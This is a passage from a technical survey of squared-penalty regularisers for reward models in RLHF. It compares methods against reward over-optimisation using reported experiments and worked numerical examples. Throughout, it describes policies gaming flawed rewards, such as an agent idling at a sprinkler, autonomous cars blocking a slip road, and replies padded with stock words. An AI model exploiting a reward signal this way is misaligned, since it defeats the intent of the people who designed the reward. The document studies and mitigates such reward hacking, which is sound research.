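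*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) uses a squared penalty on jumps in reward models for language models, but the penalty has a different meaning there. An ordinary reward model is trained only on its score at the end of a response, and its scores at earlier tokens (the short pieces of text that the model reads) are mostly noise. Nikulkov trains the score at each token to predict the final one. His smoothness term penalises the squared difference between neighbouring scores, but each update moves only the earlier score towards the later one.

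Adjusting only the earlier score during training avoids much of the bias seen in Tag. The best value for that score is then the average of the scores that could follow, so it becomes a forecast of the final reward. A forecast can still jump when something unexpected happens. In one example, a response listing the Fibonacci numbers gave 10 where 8 was correct. The score dropped sharply at the mistake and partly recovered as later numbers were correct. If training adjusted both neighbours, as it does under Zhang and colleagues' penalty, each score would settle halfway between the previous one and the expected next one, and the drop would be less sharp.

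The two penalties also act on different quantities. In a game, the policy receives the reward at every step, so smoothing changes what it receives along the way. In Nikulkov's policy training, the reward is still the score of the complete response. A token's credit is the change in score it causes, so penalising squared jumps in the score penalises the size of each token's credit.

Nikulkov varied only the smoothness weight, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. He measured how often the reward model picked the better of two responses when given just the first half of each, and how often it did so when given both in full.

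| λ | Accuracy on half responses | Accuracy on full responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 92.6% |
| 0.1 | 61.1% | 92.4% |
| 1 | 75.5% | 91.9% |
| 3 | 82.1% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 87.3% |

Up to λ = 3, smoothing makes the early scores far more informative but lowers accuracy on full responses by about one point. At λ = 10, accuracy falls on both half and full responses. A second term, which pulls every score directly towards the final one, does better with little loss of accuracy on full responses. At a weight of 0.01, it reaches 77.9% on half responses and 92.7% on full ones. Nikulkov's main models use both terms.

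Better timing didn't produce a better policy. When a language model compared answers from policies trained with the new reward model and an ordinary one, the new one won 33.7% of the time and the ordinary one 34.3%. The rest were ties or verdicts that depended on the order of the answers. Reinforcement learning usually needs a separate network to forecast rewards, but Nikulkov's reward model can do that job too. Using it for both cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. In that set-up, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was also 26% lower, for a similar score on validation prompts. That could leave less room for over-optimisation, but the score came from reward models, and Nikulkov didn't track a gold reward alongside it.

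Labels on individual steps still provide much more information than any of these methods recovers from final outcomes. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in worked maths solutions, Nikulkov reports an average score of 44.9 for his method and 43.2 for the best other method that trains only on final answers. A model trained on step labels scored 78.3, though it was nine times as large.

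## Pulling rewards towards a target other than zero

A squared penalty can pull each reward towards any target t. If t is the same for every response, the result differs little from using a target of zero. When each reward is written as t + u, t cancels from the preference loss and the penalty becomes λu², which is the usual shrinkage towards zero with t added to every reward. This shift affects a policy only in tasks where the absolute level of reward matters, for example where an agent can end an episode early and a higher reward per step makes it worth continuing.

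A target has a different effect from zero when it varies from response to response, or when it applies to the margin between two rewards. The learned reward then depends partly on how good the target is. Researchers have used a hand-written reward function, numerical ratings, and a fixed margin as targets.

### How an error in the target reaches the reward

Suppose the targets for A and B differ by M, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the two squared distances from target. The condition for the best margin, which was p − σ(m) = λm for shrinkage towards zero, becomes

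p − σ(m) = λ(m − M)

If M equals log(p/(1 − p)), the margin that the plain preference loss would choose, the penalty does not distort the learned margin. If M is off by a small amount, the learned margin is off by λ/(λ + p(1 − p)) times that amount. The table gives this fraction.

| Share of annotators preferring A | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 29% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
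| 99% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| No comparisons | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Comparisons correct errors in the target best when annotators are divided. When nearly all of them agree, the logistic function is almost flat, so the target largely determines the difference in reward. An error in the target can also reverse the order of the two responses. If a fraction p of annotators prefer A, this happens when the target puts B ahead by more than (p − ½)/λ. For a 90% preference, that threshold is 4 at λ = 0.1 and 0.4 at λ = 1.

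The last row applies to responses that the penalty covers but nobody has compared. Gao and colleagues traced most over-optimisation to regions without training data, and shrinking rewards towards zero there gives no information about which responses are good. An accurate target does, but if the target is inaccurate, the reward model takes on its whole error because there are no labels to correct it.

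### A reward function that people wrote

Designers of simulated agents often write the reward by hand, and the agent then finds behaviour that the formula rewards and the designer never wanted. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction g from preferences:

learned reward = written reward + g

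In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and compare its trajectories (complete records of behaviour) with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations. They then retrain g on all the labels collected so far. With A as the preferred trajectory and B as the rejected one, the loss is

preference loss + λ₁ × average over agreed pairs of (g(A)² + g(B)²) + λ₂ × average over disputed pairs of g(A)²

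Here g(A) is the total correction over the trajectory, with later steps discounted. A pair is agreed if the written reward already ranks it the same way as the label, and disputed otherwise.

Both extra terms are squared penalties. Since g is the learned reward minus the written one, g(A)² is the squared distance between the two totals for A. The target for each trajectory is therefore its total under the written reward. When the written reward ranks a pair correctly, the method pulls both trajectories towards their targets. When it ranks a pair incorrectly, the method pulls only the preferred trajectory, A, towards its target. Raising A or lowering B would fix the order, but only raising A incurs a penalty, so the correction mostly lowers B. This suits written rewards that score bad behaviour too highly.

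The disputed term doesn't limit how far B's reward can fall, so it doesn't keep the margin finite. The penalties also act on totals, so a correction of +5 at one step and −5 at the next is barely penalised. The jump penalty from the previous section would discourage that.

The simplest of the four test environments shows why the target helps. An agent has to water tomatoes, but the written reward also gives reward at a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered, so the policy goes there and stays. The reference policy visits only three of the tomatoes. Its trajectories are usually preferred in the comparisons, and with the plain preference loss, the correction raises the reward for everything the reference policy does. The next policy then imitates the reference policy and ignores the other tomatoes. With the penalties, the correction lowers the reward at the sprinkler and keeps the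 written reward for the other tomatoes.

| Environment | Flaw in the written reward | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Mitigation | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Glucose Monitoring | Measures the cost of treatment instead of health risk | Cheap treatment that harms the patient | 1,521 |
| Traffic Control | Measures average speed instead of commuting time | Autonomous cars block a slip road to keep the motorway fast | 361 |
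| AI Safety Gridworld | Includes reward at the sprinkler | The agent stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated all the labels from each environment's true reward. Policies trained with repair beat the reference policy in all four environments. After two rounds, repair was well ahead of the five alternatives everywhere except Traffic Control, where it matched a method that learns the reward from scratch. In a larger test with nine random seeds, repair significantly beat every rerun alternative in at least one round in all environments except Traffic Control. One significant round out of several is a lenient standard, but no alternative significantly beat repair after the first labels came in.

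Replacing the full loss with the plain preference loss lowered returns and made them less stable in all four environments, which is good evidence that the penalties matter to the trained policy. But the penalties aren't sufficient, since adding them to rival repair methods that choose their comparisons differently closed the gap only in Traffic Control.

Removing one of the two penalties hurt only in Pandemic Mitigation, where the agreed-pair penalty mattered more, and Glucose Monitoring, where the disputed-pair penalty did. Either penalty was enough in the other two environments, perhaps because the two overlap. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare every sampled reference trajectory with every sampled policy trajectory, so the same reference trajectory can appear in both agreed and disputed pairs. Either penalty then holds that trajectory's correction near zero.

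The Glucose Monitoring result fits their explanation less well. Removing the disputed-pair term did the most damage there, although we might expect the term to get in the way. It is meant for written rewards that are too generous, and the written reward there is too harsh on good treatment because good treatment costs money. Perhaps the term's main benefit is to limit how far the correction raises the reward for the reference policy's behaviour, whether or not the written reward is generous.

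They also tested for over-optimisation by training new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than policies were trained during the repair process. In Traffic Control and Pandemic Mitigation, the true return held steady or improved. In Glucose Monitoring it eventually fell, so the repaired reward still had errors that a policy could exploit. They didn't run the same test on rewards repaired without the penalties, so it is unclear how much of the robustness in the other two environments came from the penalties.

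#### When the written reward is wrong in other ways

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set both weights to 10 divided by the number of agreed pairs, so the pull towards the written reward fades as labels accumulate. The labels can then outweigh a bad target, but only if they include the right comparisons.

In one of their small examples, the agent chooses a single state to visit, and the written reward underrates the best one. The first repair leads the policy to a better state than the one the reference policy chooses. From then on, the labels agree with the written reward, so the penalty discourages any further change. The best state stays underrated, and the policy never tries it. Their theoretical guarantee allows this outcome. Assuming noiseless labels and penalties that shrink to zero, it ensures only that the policy, once it stops changing, does at least as well as the reference policy.

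The method worked with moderately bad targets. When the written reward in the gridworld penalised visits to three of the tomatoes, repair needed more comparisons but still came close to the best possible return. It failed to come close to that return when a randomly initialised network replaced the written reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that learning from scratch is probably better when no informative reward is available.

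In the gridworld, a small increase in label noise made no difference, but doubling the noise parameter also lowered performance. Doubling it turns a label that is right 90% of the time into one that is right 75% of the time. One reason for the drop could be that a wrong label also puts its pair in the wrong group. If the sprinkler trajectory wins a comparison by chance, the pair counts as agreed, and the penalty then protects the reward for standing at the sprinkler.

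### Numerical ratings

For chatbots, nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can rate one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on preference pairs and ratings together. (They are a different team from the one that penalised jumps in reward.) One network turns a response into a hidden state. A first output layer, or head, computes an ordinary reward from it, and a second predicts several ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The loss is

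average of −log σ(m) + λ × average of the squared distance between predicted and actual ratings

with λ = 1 by default. They call the method SMORM.

The policy can train on the average of the two heads or on the preference head alone. In the second case, the squared error affects the reward only through the hidden state from which the network computes it. The method is then less closely related to the penalties in earlier sections, and the formula for errors in the target does not apply exactly.

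#### The argument for sharing a network

Chosen responses usually deserve higher ratings than rejected ones, so the two tasks should favour similar features. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the preference score harder to exploit. Under their assumptions, every response satisfies

average predicted rating ≥ c × preference score − ε

for some constants c and ε. If c is positive, a policy can't raise the preference score indefinitely without also raising the predicted ratings.

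The guarantee restricts the policy only if ε is small, and the paper doesn't estimate ε. The proof assumes that hidden states have a limited size, which already limits both scores, so an inequality of this form holds for any c if ε is large enough. The guarantee also applies only to predicted ratings, and an unfamiliar response could have a misleading hidden state that raises both scores at once.

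The second, statistical argument for joint training is that ratings provide extra information about the shared network's parameters, which should make the estimates of those parameters more precise. The derivation assumes these estimates are unbiased. If raters consistently overrate long answers, more ratings will make the estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong values.

#### Results when policies optimise the reward

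Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) and used them to optimise a Gemma policy. A separate 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. They ran reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5.

When the preference pairs and the policy's prompts came from the same dataset, the policy trained on a plain reward model clearly over-optimised. Its gold score rose slowly and then fell while the learned reward kept climbing. With SMORM, the gold score kept rising. In best-of-n with the Gemma reward models, the plain model's gold score similarly fell as n grew, while SMORM's rose.

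When the reward models were trained on preference pairs from a different dataset, SMORM again did better with both sizes of reward model, though the plain Mistral model no longer showed clear over-optimisation. Training two separate Gemma models, one on preferences and one on ratings, and averaging their scores worked well in reinforcement learning but did worse than the plain reward model in best-of-n, which supports sharing the network. The preference head alone did about as well as the average of both heads, so most of the benefit seems to come through the hidden state.

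GPT-4o compared the trained policies' answers to 500 prompts. In two data settings, the policy trained with SMORM beat the one trained with the plain reward model 76% and 71% of the time. It beat the policy trained with GRM, a reward model that also learns to generate text, 70% and 66% of the time.

SMORM also learned from more information than the plain reward model did. The rating data might help as much if it were converted into preference pairs and used without the squared error. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this for benchmark accuracy. They turned one set of ratings into preference pairs, then trained one model on the pairs alone and another on the pairs plus the original ratings. Average accuracy was 52.9% for the first model and 56.4% for the second. They have no such control for policy training, so the better gold scores could come from the extra data, the squared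 error or both.

Another experiment tracked five rated attributes as the policies trained. With the plain reward model, complexity and verbosity rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM's preference head, all five rose. However, the scores came from SMORM's rating head, which shares a network with the preference head used to train the second policy, so the result for the plain reward model is more convincing than the result for SMORM.

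#### Whose ratings

Using ratings assumes that the people or models giving them apply the scale consistently and mean the same thing by quality as the annotators who supply the preferences. Zhang and colleagues warn that when language models write the ratings, the reward model can inherit their biases and pass them on to the policy. To support using human ratings, they cite a Gemma model that scored 55.8% on RewardBench, a test of reward-model accuracy, when trained only on 20,000 human-rated responses, against 50.6% with 240,000 responses rated by GPT. But Mistral scored 66.0% with the human ratings and 76.3% with the GPT ratings, so the comparison gives no general reason to prefer either source.

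Preference pairs can correct some errors in the ratings. With the human ratings, adding preference pairs raised the accuracy of Mistral's rating head from 66.0% to 79.9%. The preference head did better than a reward model trained on preferences alone when λ, the weight on the ratings, was 0.1 or 1, but slightly worse when it was 10.

### A fixed margin for the policy's own reward

Some methods train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They reverse the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which gives the reward that any policy implies:

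r(A) = β × log(policy's probability of A / reference policy's probability of A) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels in the margin. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) puts this implied margin into the Bradley-Terry loss. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses squared error instead. In the form that Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, the loss is

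average of (m − 1)²

With a unanimous label, DPO's loss has no finite best margin, so the policy can always lower it by making the rejected response less likely, whatever the value of β. IPO's loss is 1 at a margin of 0, falls to 0 at a margin of 1, and is back to 1 at a margin of 2. Any further growth makes it worse. If a fraction p of annotators choose A, the best margin is

m = 2p − 1

This is 0.2 for a 60% preference, 0.8 for a 90% preference and never more than 1. It is exactly proportional to how far the vote share exceeds one half, whereas heavy shrinkage towards zero only approaches this proportionality.

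A finite margin can still mean a large change in the policy. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 means that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times what it was under the reference policy.

The target of 1 is arbitrary, because doubling it has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β. IPO also assumes that every labelled pair should have the same margin, which can't always be right. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and A always beats C. If the first two margins are 1, the margin between A and C has to be 2, but its target is also 1. The best compromise gives margins of 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33, so all three miss the target. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such conflict, because increasing any of the margins reduces it.

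#### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The early evidence on over-optimisation covers DPO, IPO and related methods together. Nguyen and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Rafailov and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, which found that performance tends to decline more as the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy grows. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to a lack of coverage, because the training data contain only responses collected in advance and optimising the loss can raise the probability of responses unlike any of them. Tang and colleagues found that methods which sample new responses during training also over-optimise, but less. They concluded that the coverage and quality of the data don't convincingly explain the difference.

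A finite margin doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves the level free, much as the preference loss does in an ordinary reward model. There, adding a constant to both rewards is harmless. In a policy, probabilities have to sum to 1, so lowering both responses makes others more likely. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 10% each, and β is 0.5. Both of these policies have an IPO loss of zero:

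| | Probability of A | Probability of B | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| A rises and B falls | 27.2% | 3.7% | 69.1% |
| Both fall | 5.0% | 0.7% | 94.3% |

In the last row, the policy has become less likely to give the preferred answer, and 14 percentage points of probability have gone to responses that nobody compared.

Nguyen and colleagues' explanation depends on where the responses come from. Expanding the IPO loss gives 1 − 2m + m². The −2m term favours a larger margin, and the m² term limits it. If the responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of m² points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL penalty. If they come from the reference policy, as in a fixed dataset, the two gradients align only while the policies are close. Once the policies diverge, an extra part of the gradient pushes down the probability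 of both responses in a pair, as in the last row of the table.

An example with four possible actions illustrates this. The best action has a reward of 1, but the reference policy chooses it only 10% of the time. With a strong KL penalty (large β), the gradients of the squared term and the KL penalty point in nearly the same direction. As β falls and the ideal policy moves away from the reference, the gradients quickly become less aligned and can even point in opposite directions.

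The remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight, which is the policy's probability of A divided by the reference probability, times the same ratio for B. The weight is 1 for the second row of the table and about 0.03 for the third, so a pair has little further influence once both of its responses have become unlikely. In the four-action example, weighting kept the two gradients closely aligned at every β. A few pairs can have enormous weights, so the method caps them. (The printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, which would set a minimum instead, but the text describes a maximum.)

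In their language-model experiments, Nguyen and colleagues report less over-optimisation than with the unweighted methods or other regularised versions, especially when β is small. But the weights only change how much the existing pairs count. If the policy has shifted towards responses that aren't in the dataset, reweighting can't provide labels for them.

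## What the penalties change in the trained policy, and what they cannot change

A squared penalty affects the policy only through the finished reward model's scores. It can shift those scores, shrink them all by the same factor, shrink some more than others, or change which of two responses scores higher. A shift makes no difference to a chatbot that receives one score per answer. The five penalties therefore differ in how much of their effect reaches the policy.

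| Penalty on | Direct change to the learned reward | What reaches the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The size of every reward | Centres the scores and shrinks large margins most | Smaller and more even margins |
| The sum of a pair | Removes a separate constant for each prompt | Nothing from isolated pairs; smaller and sometimes reversed margins where comparisons overlap |
| The mean of a batch | Removes one constant from all scores | Nothing directly |
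| Jumps between time steps | Moves reward from one step to another | The new timing, if the agent receives a reward at every step |
| Distance from a target | Pulls scores towards the target | The target's information and its errors, if the target differs between responses |

The entry for the batch mean follows from the formula alone and doesn't explain the differences that Hong and colleagues measured.

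### A smaller reward and a larger β

The usual training objective is the average reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y and π₀(y) for the reference probability. To find the best policy, define a third distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

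β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect the first term, and the second is smallest when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

Rewards appear in the formula for the ideal policy only as r/β, so dividing every reward by a constant c has the same effect as multiplying β by c. Direct Preference Optimisation has a similar property. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) adds a parameter for the scale of the annotators' noise and finds that the loss depends on the KL coefficient and that scale only through their ratio.

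For two responses, the formula gives

odds of A against B = reference odds × exp(m/β)

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either response, and β is 0.5. If 90% of annotators prefer A, the plain Bradley-Terry margin is 2.20 and the trained policy's odds of giving A are 81 to 1. A penalty on size with λ = 0.1 reduces the margin to 1.24 and the odds to about 12 to 1. Keeping the plain reward and raising β to about 0.89 has the same effect on this pair. With these settings, the two remedies differ only on other pairs.

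| Share of annotators preferring A | Plain reward, β = 0.5 | Penalised reward, β = 0.5 | Plain reward, β ≈ 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 90% | 81 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 99% | 9,801 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 180 to 1 |
| 100% | no limit | 26 to 1 | no limit |

Compared with the higher β, the penalty keeps a little more of the weak preference and much less of the strong ones. This difference is the only effect in the example that changing β can't reproduce. Most of the fall in the odds from 81 to 12 is a change of scale, and a developer may well undo it by tuning β after adding the penalty. Lowering β to about 0.28 restores the odds of 81 to 1, and gives odds of about 2.8 to 1 for the 60% preference and 280 to 1 for the 99% preference.

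Uneven shrinkage helps if the largest rewards are the least reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous. Suppose the reference policy gives one bad response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 20 while scoring everything else about 0. At β = 1, the ideal policy gives that response 99.8% of the time. Doubling β cuts this to about 2%, but it also weakens correct distinctions. Raising a response's reward from 0 to 1 now multiplies its odds against any other response by only 1.6, instead of 2.7.

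If a squared penalty instead cut the mistaken score from 20 to 2 and left the rewards near 1 almost unchanged, the probability of the bad response would remain about seven in a million with β still at 1. This is the best case for the penalty over a higher β. It depends on the penalty reducing the mistaken score, and the penalty would reduce a correct score of 20 by just as much.

The equivalence between scale and β also holds only at the optimum, which real training may not reach. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two other settings with the same theoretical optimum. One repeatedly replaced the reference policy with the current policy, and the other used a lower β. After k rounds, the first multiplies the original reference probability by exp(kr/β), as dividing β by k would. The learned reward behaved as predicted,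 but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements than with the lower β. A penalised reward and a matching β could differ in practice for a similar reason.

### Where the scale drops out

Best-of-n keeps the response with the highest score, however high that score is. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this exactly. Let u be a response's position among all the responses that the policy might give to a prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that position. The expected quality of the best of n is then

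∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the result unchanged. With n = 64, about 47% of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. A squared penalty can therefore help best-of-n only by changing the order of responses, mainly near the top.

Making the scores less extreme doesn't change which response best-of-n selects if their order stays the same, even when the errors are heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues analyse a score made up of a bounded true quality plus an independent error. With normally distributed errors, taking more samples keeps improving the selected response. With heavy-tailed errors, the selected response eventually becomes no better on average than a random one, because a very high score almost always means a very large error. Compressing the scores would make that error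 look moderate, but best-of-n would still select the same response. The bad response that scored 20 in the earlier example would still be selected whenever it appeared in the sample, even if its score were reduced to 2.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-n, and its objective likewise uses only the ranking of the rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that depends on the scale of the rewards. This variant draws n responses and picks one at random, favouring those with higher rewards. It divides the rewards by a temperature, which serves the same purpose as β.

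Some reinforcement-learning methods also remove the scale. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

As Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, shifting or rescaling the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Rewards of 0, 1 and 5 give advantages of −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and so do rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. Shrinking the rewards unevenly, to 0, 0.8 and 2 for example, does change the advantages, and the middle one rises to −0.16. In groups of two, uneven shrinkage has no effect, because the better response always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, unless their rewards are equal.

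With standardisation, therefore, shrinking every reward no longer weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun also find that GRPO's version of that penalty leads to a different ideal policy from the exponential formula, so the odds in the table above don't apply to GRPO.

Developers can switch off the division in Hugging Face's TRL library with `scale_rewards=False`, but the *TRL documentation* warns that the size of each update then depends directly on the raw rewards. It also describes dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which cancels a factor common to all rewards but still gives larger advantages to prompts whose responses have widely spread rewards.

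Scale matters again when the learned reward is only one part of the total. Suppose one response has a learned reward of 2 and a formatting reward of 0, and another has 0 and 1. The totals are 2 and 1, so training favours the first response. Dividing the learned rewards by four makes the totals 0.5 and 1, so training favours the second. Standardising the totals doesn't change their order. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling one reward can change how GRPO orders responses, and proposes a version in which it doesn't. Adding a squared penalty to one reward model may therefore unintentionally shift the balance between objectives.

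### Responses that are missing from the training data

The reward model's loss usually includes the penalty only for responses in its training data, but the policy later writes new ones. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much this matters. They modelled which tokens could come next in the reward model's training data, and called a response supported if this next-token model allowed every token in it. They then collected responses that policies produced during training and paired each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt.

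In one study, the reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.91% of the pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its ordinary test set. On pairs with unsupported responses, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The share of unsupported responses grew as training progressed. Average accuracy on held-out training data would not have revealed the problem, because such data contain few unsupported responses.

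A squared penalty can change the scores of unfamiliar responses because the same network scores all responses, but the formula doesn't determine how those scores change. If the penalty also covers unlabelled behaviour, as in Hejna and Sadigh's method, the value it pulls unknown responses towards matters.

### Average or bad

When the training scores are centred, a reward of zero is an average score. Pulling an unfamiliar response's reward towards zero therefore makes the response look better than every known response with a negative reward. Pessimistic methods instead give unfamiliar responses a low score, on the grounds that a policy should not move towards a response without evidence that it is good.

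*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which a beats b. The reference policy produces a and b 45% of the time each and c 10%.

Suppose a squared penalty with λ = 0.1 covers all three responses. The rewards are then about 0.82 for a, −0.82 for b and 0 for c. The reward model ranks c, the worst response, above b, the middle one, because nobody compared c with anything. A pessimistic rule might give c the lowest known reward, −0.82. The ideal policies at β = 0.5 are as follows.

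| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Unknown response scored 0 | 92.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Unknown response scored −0.82 | 95.5% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

The difference is small because a is both known and good. It would grow if most of the policy's familiar responses were poor, or if there were thousands of unknown responses like c.

Liu and colleagues build pessimism into the choice of reward. Their theoretical method trains the policy against a reward function that fits the preference data while giving the policy's own responses as little reward as possible. Rewards can fall furthest for responses the data contain little information about, because lowering the reward of a well-covered response soon worsens the fit. The practical version is Direct Preference Optimisation with an added loss for imitating good responses, such as the preferred ones in the data.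 In the example, the added loss leads the policy to choose a every time, while a policy that splits its choices between a and c does equally well on the unmodified loss. They note that the KL weight in the unmodified loss changes only the size of each example's gradient, whereas the added loss also changes its direction.

In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the best estimate for any response outside the data is the overall average. This works for an unknown response picked at random, but a policy in training moves towards the responses with the highest learned rewards, which are more likely than others to have scores that are too high. The average is also taken over the training responses, most of which are coherent answers written by people or capable models, so a string of rare tokens is probably worse than average.

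Pessimism also makes the policy avoid unfamiliar responses that are excellent. Dai and colleagues limit this problem by giving the lowest possible value only to unsupported tokens. Their method leaves the value of supported tokens unchanged for a policy that stays within the data, whereas they criticise KL penalties and ensembles of reward models for also lowering the value of familiar responses. Their method still can't find a good answer that requires a token that never appears in that position in the data.

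### Other ways of handling unfamiliar responses

Ensembles detect unfamiliar responses through differences between their models' scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The variance term is a different kind of squared penalty. It penalises differences between the models' scores on the responses the policy is writing, so it can lower the reward for an answer unlike anything in the training data.

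"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judgement, and in some runs mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average for single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's minimum score, or its mean minus a variance penalty, produced no over-optimisation, even at n = 12,500. Using the plain mean did lead to over-optimisation with noisy labels, since one model's very high score can still raise the mean.

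In reinforcement learning, the minimum and variance rules for ensembles needed some help from the KL penalty. With β = 0.01, they prevented over-optimisation without noticeably lowering the final gold score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered that score considerably. Squared penalties can usefully be judged by the same standard, which is whether they prevent over-optimisation with less loss of gold score than a larger β causes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles still fail when all the members share an error.

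Combining the variance rule with a squared penalty on reward size would need care, because shrinking the rewards weakens the deduction for disagreement relative to the average reward. Halving all the rewards, for example, halves the average but divides the variance by four.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach with GRM, the text-generating reward model used as a baseline for the rating-based method in the previous section. A reward model normally loses its ability to write text when it learns to score. GRM keeps its original text output layer alongside the new reward layer, and a second loss trains it to keep generating good responses. This preserves general features in the hidden states, which the network also uses to score unfamiliar answers.

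With 400,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter network, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out data from the same source. On HHH-Alignment, a test with different prompts and responses, it rose from 73.4% to 79.8%, while an ensemble of three reached 76.8%. The gain was larger on unfamiliar data, as one would want from a defence against over-optimisation. By contrast, Hong and colleagues, using other models and tests, found that their batch-mean penalty left the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data mostly unchanged.

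Yang and colleagues also optimised policies against the reward models and scored the results with a gold model. In best-of-n sampling with 7-billion-parameter reward models, the gold score reached 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the plain reward model. In reinforcement learning, the baselines' gold scores began to fall early while GRM's kept rising. Mislabelling 25% of the pairs made over-optimisation worse for most methods, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall significantly afterwards.

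*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that, unlike ensembles and GRM, learns from what the policy does during training. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their reward scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty each time. A smaller model checks every response against the current list and deducts 0.5 from the reward for each penalty that applies.

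They tested the method, Dynalize, on replies to counselling patients and on short stories. External benchmarks served as the measure of quality.

| | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward-model score late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Counselling, benchmark at step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward-model score late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| Stories, benchmark at step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

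The policies trained with penalties had lower learned rewards and better benchmark scores than those trained without them. Stopping the runs without penalties at their best point would have recovered only part of the difference, because their best benchmark scores, 3.69 and 58.9, were still below the final scores with penalties. The policies trained without penalties also had easily recognisable habits. By the end, about 60% of their counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

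The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could favour the method. A different judge, Kimi-K3, gave a similar gap, 3.54 against 4.06. The method can act only after a habit appears, and checking every response takes extra computation.

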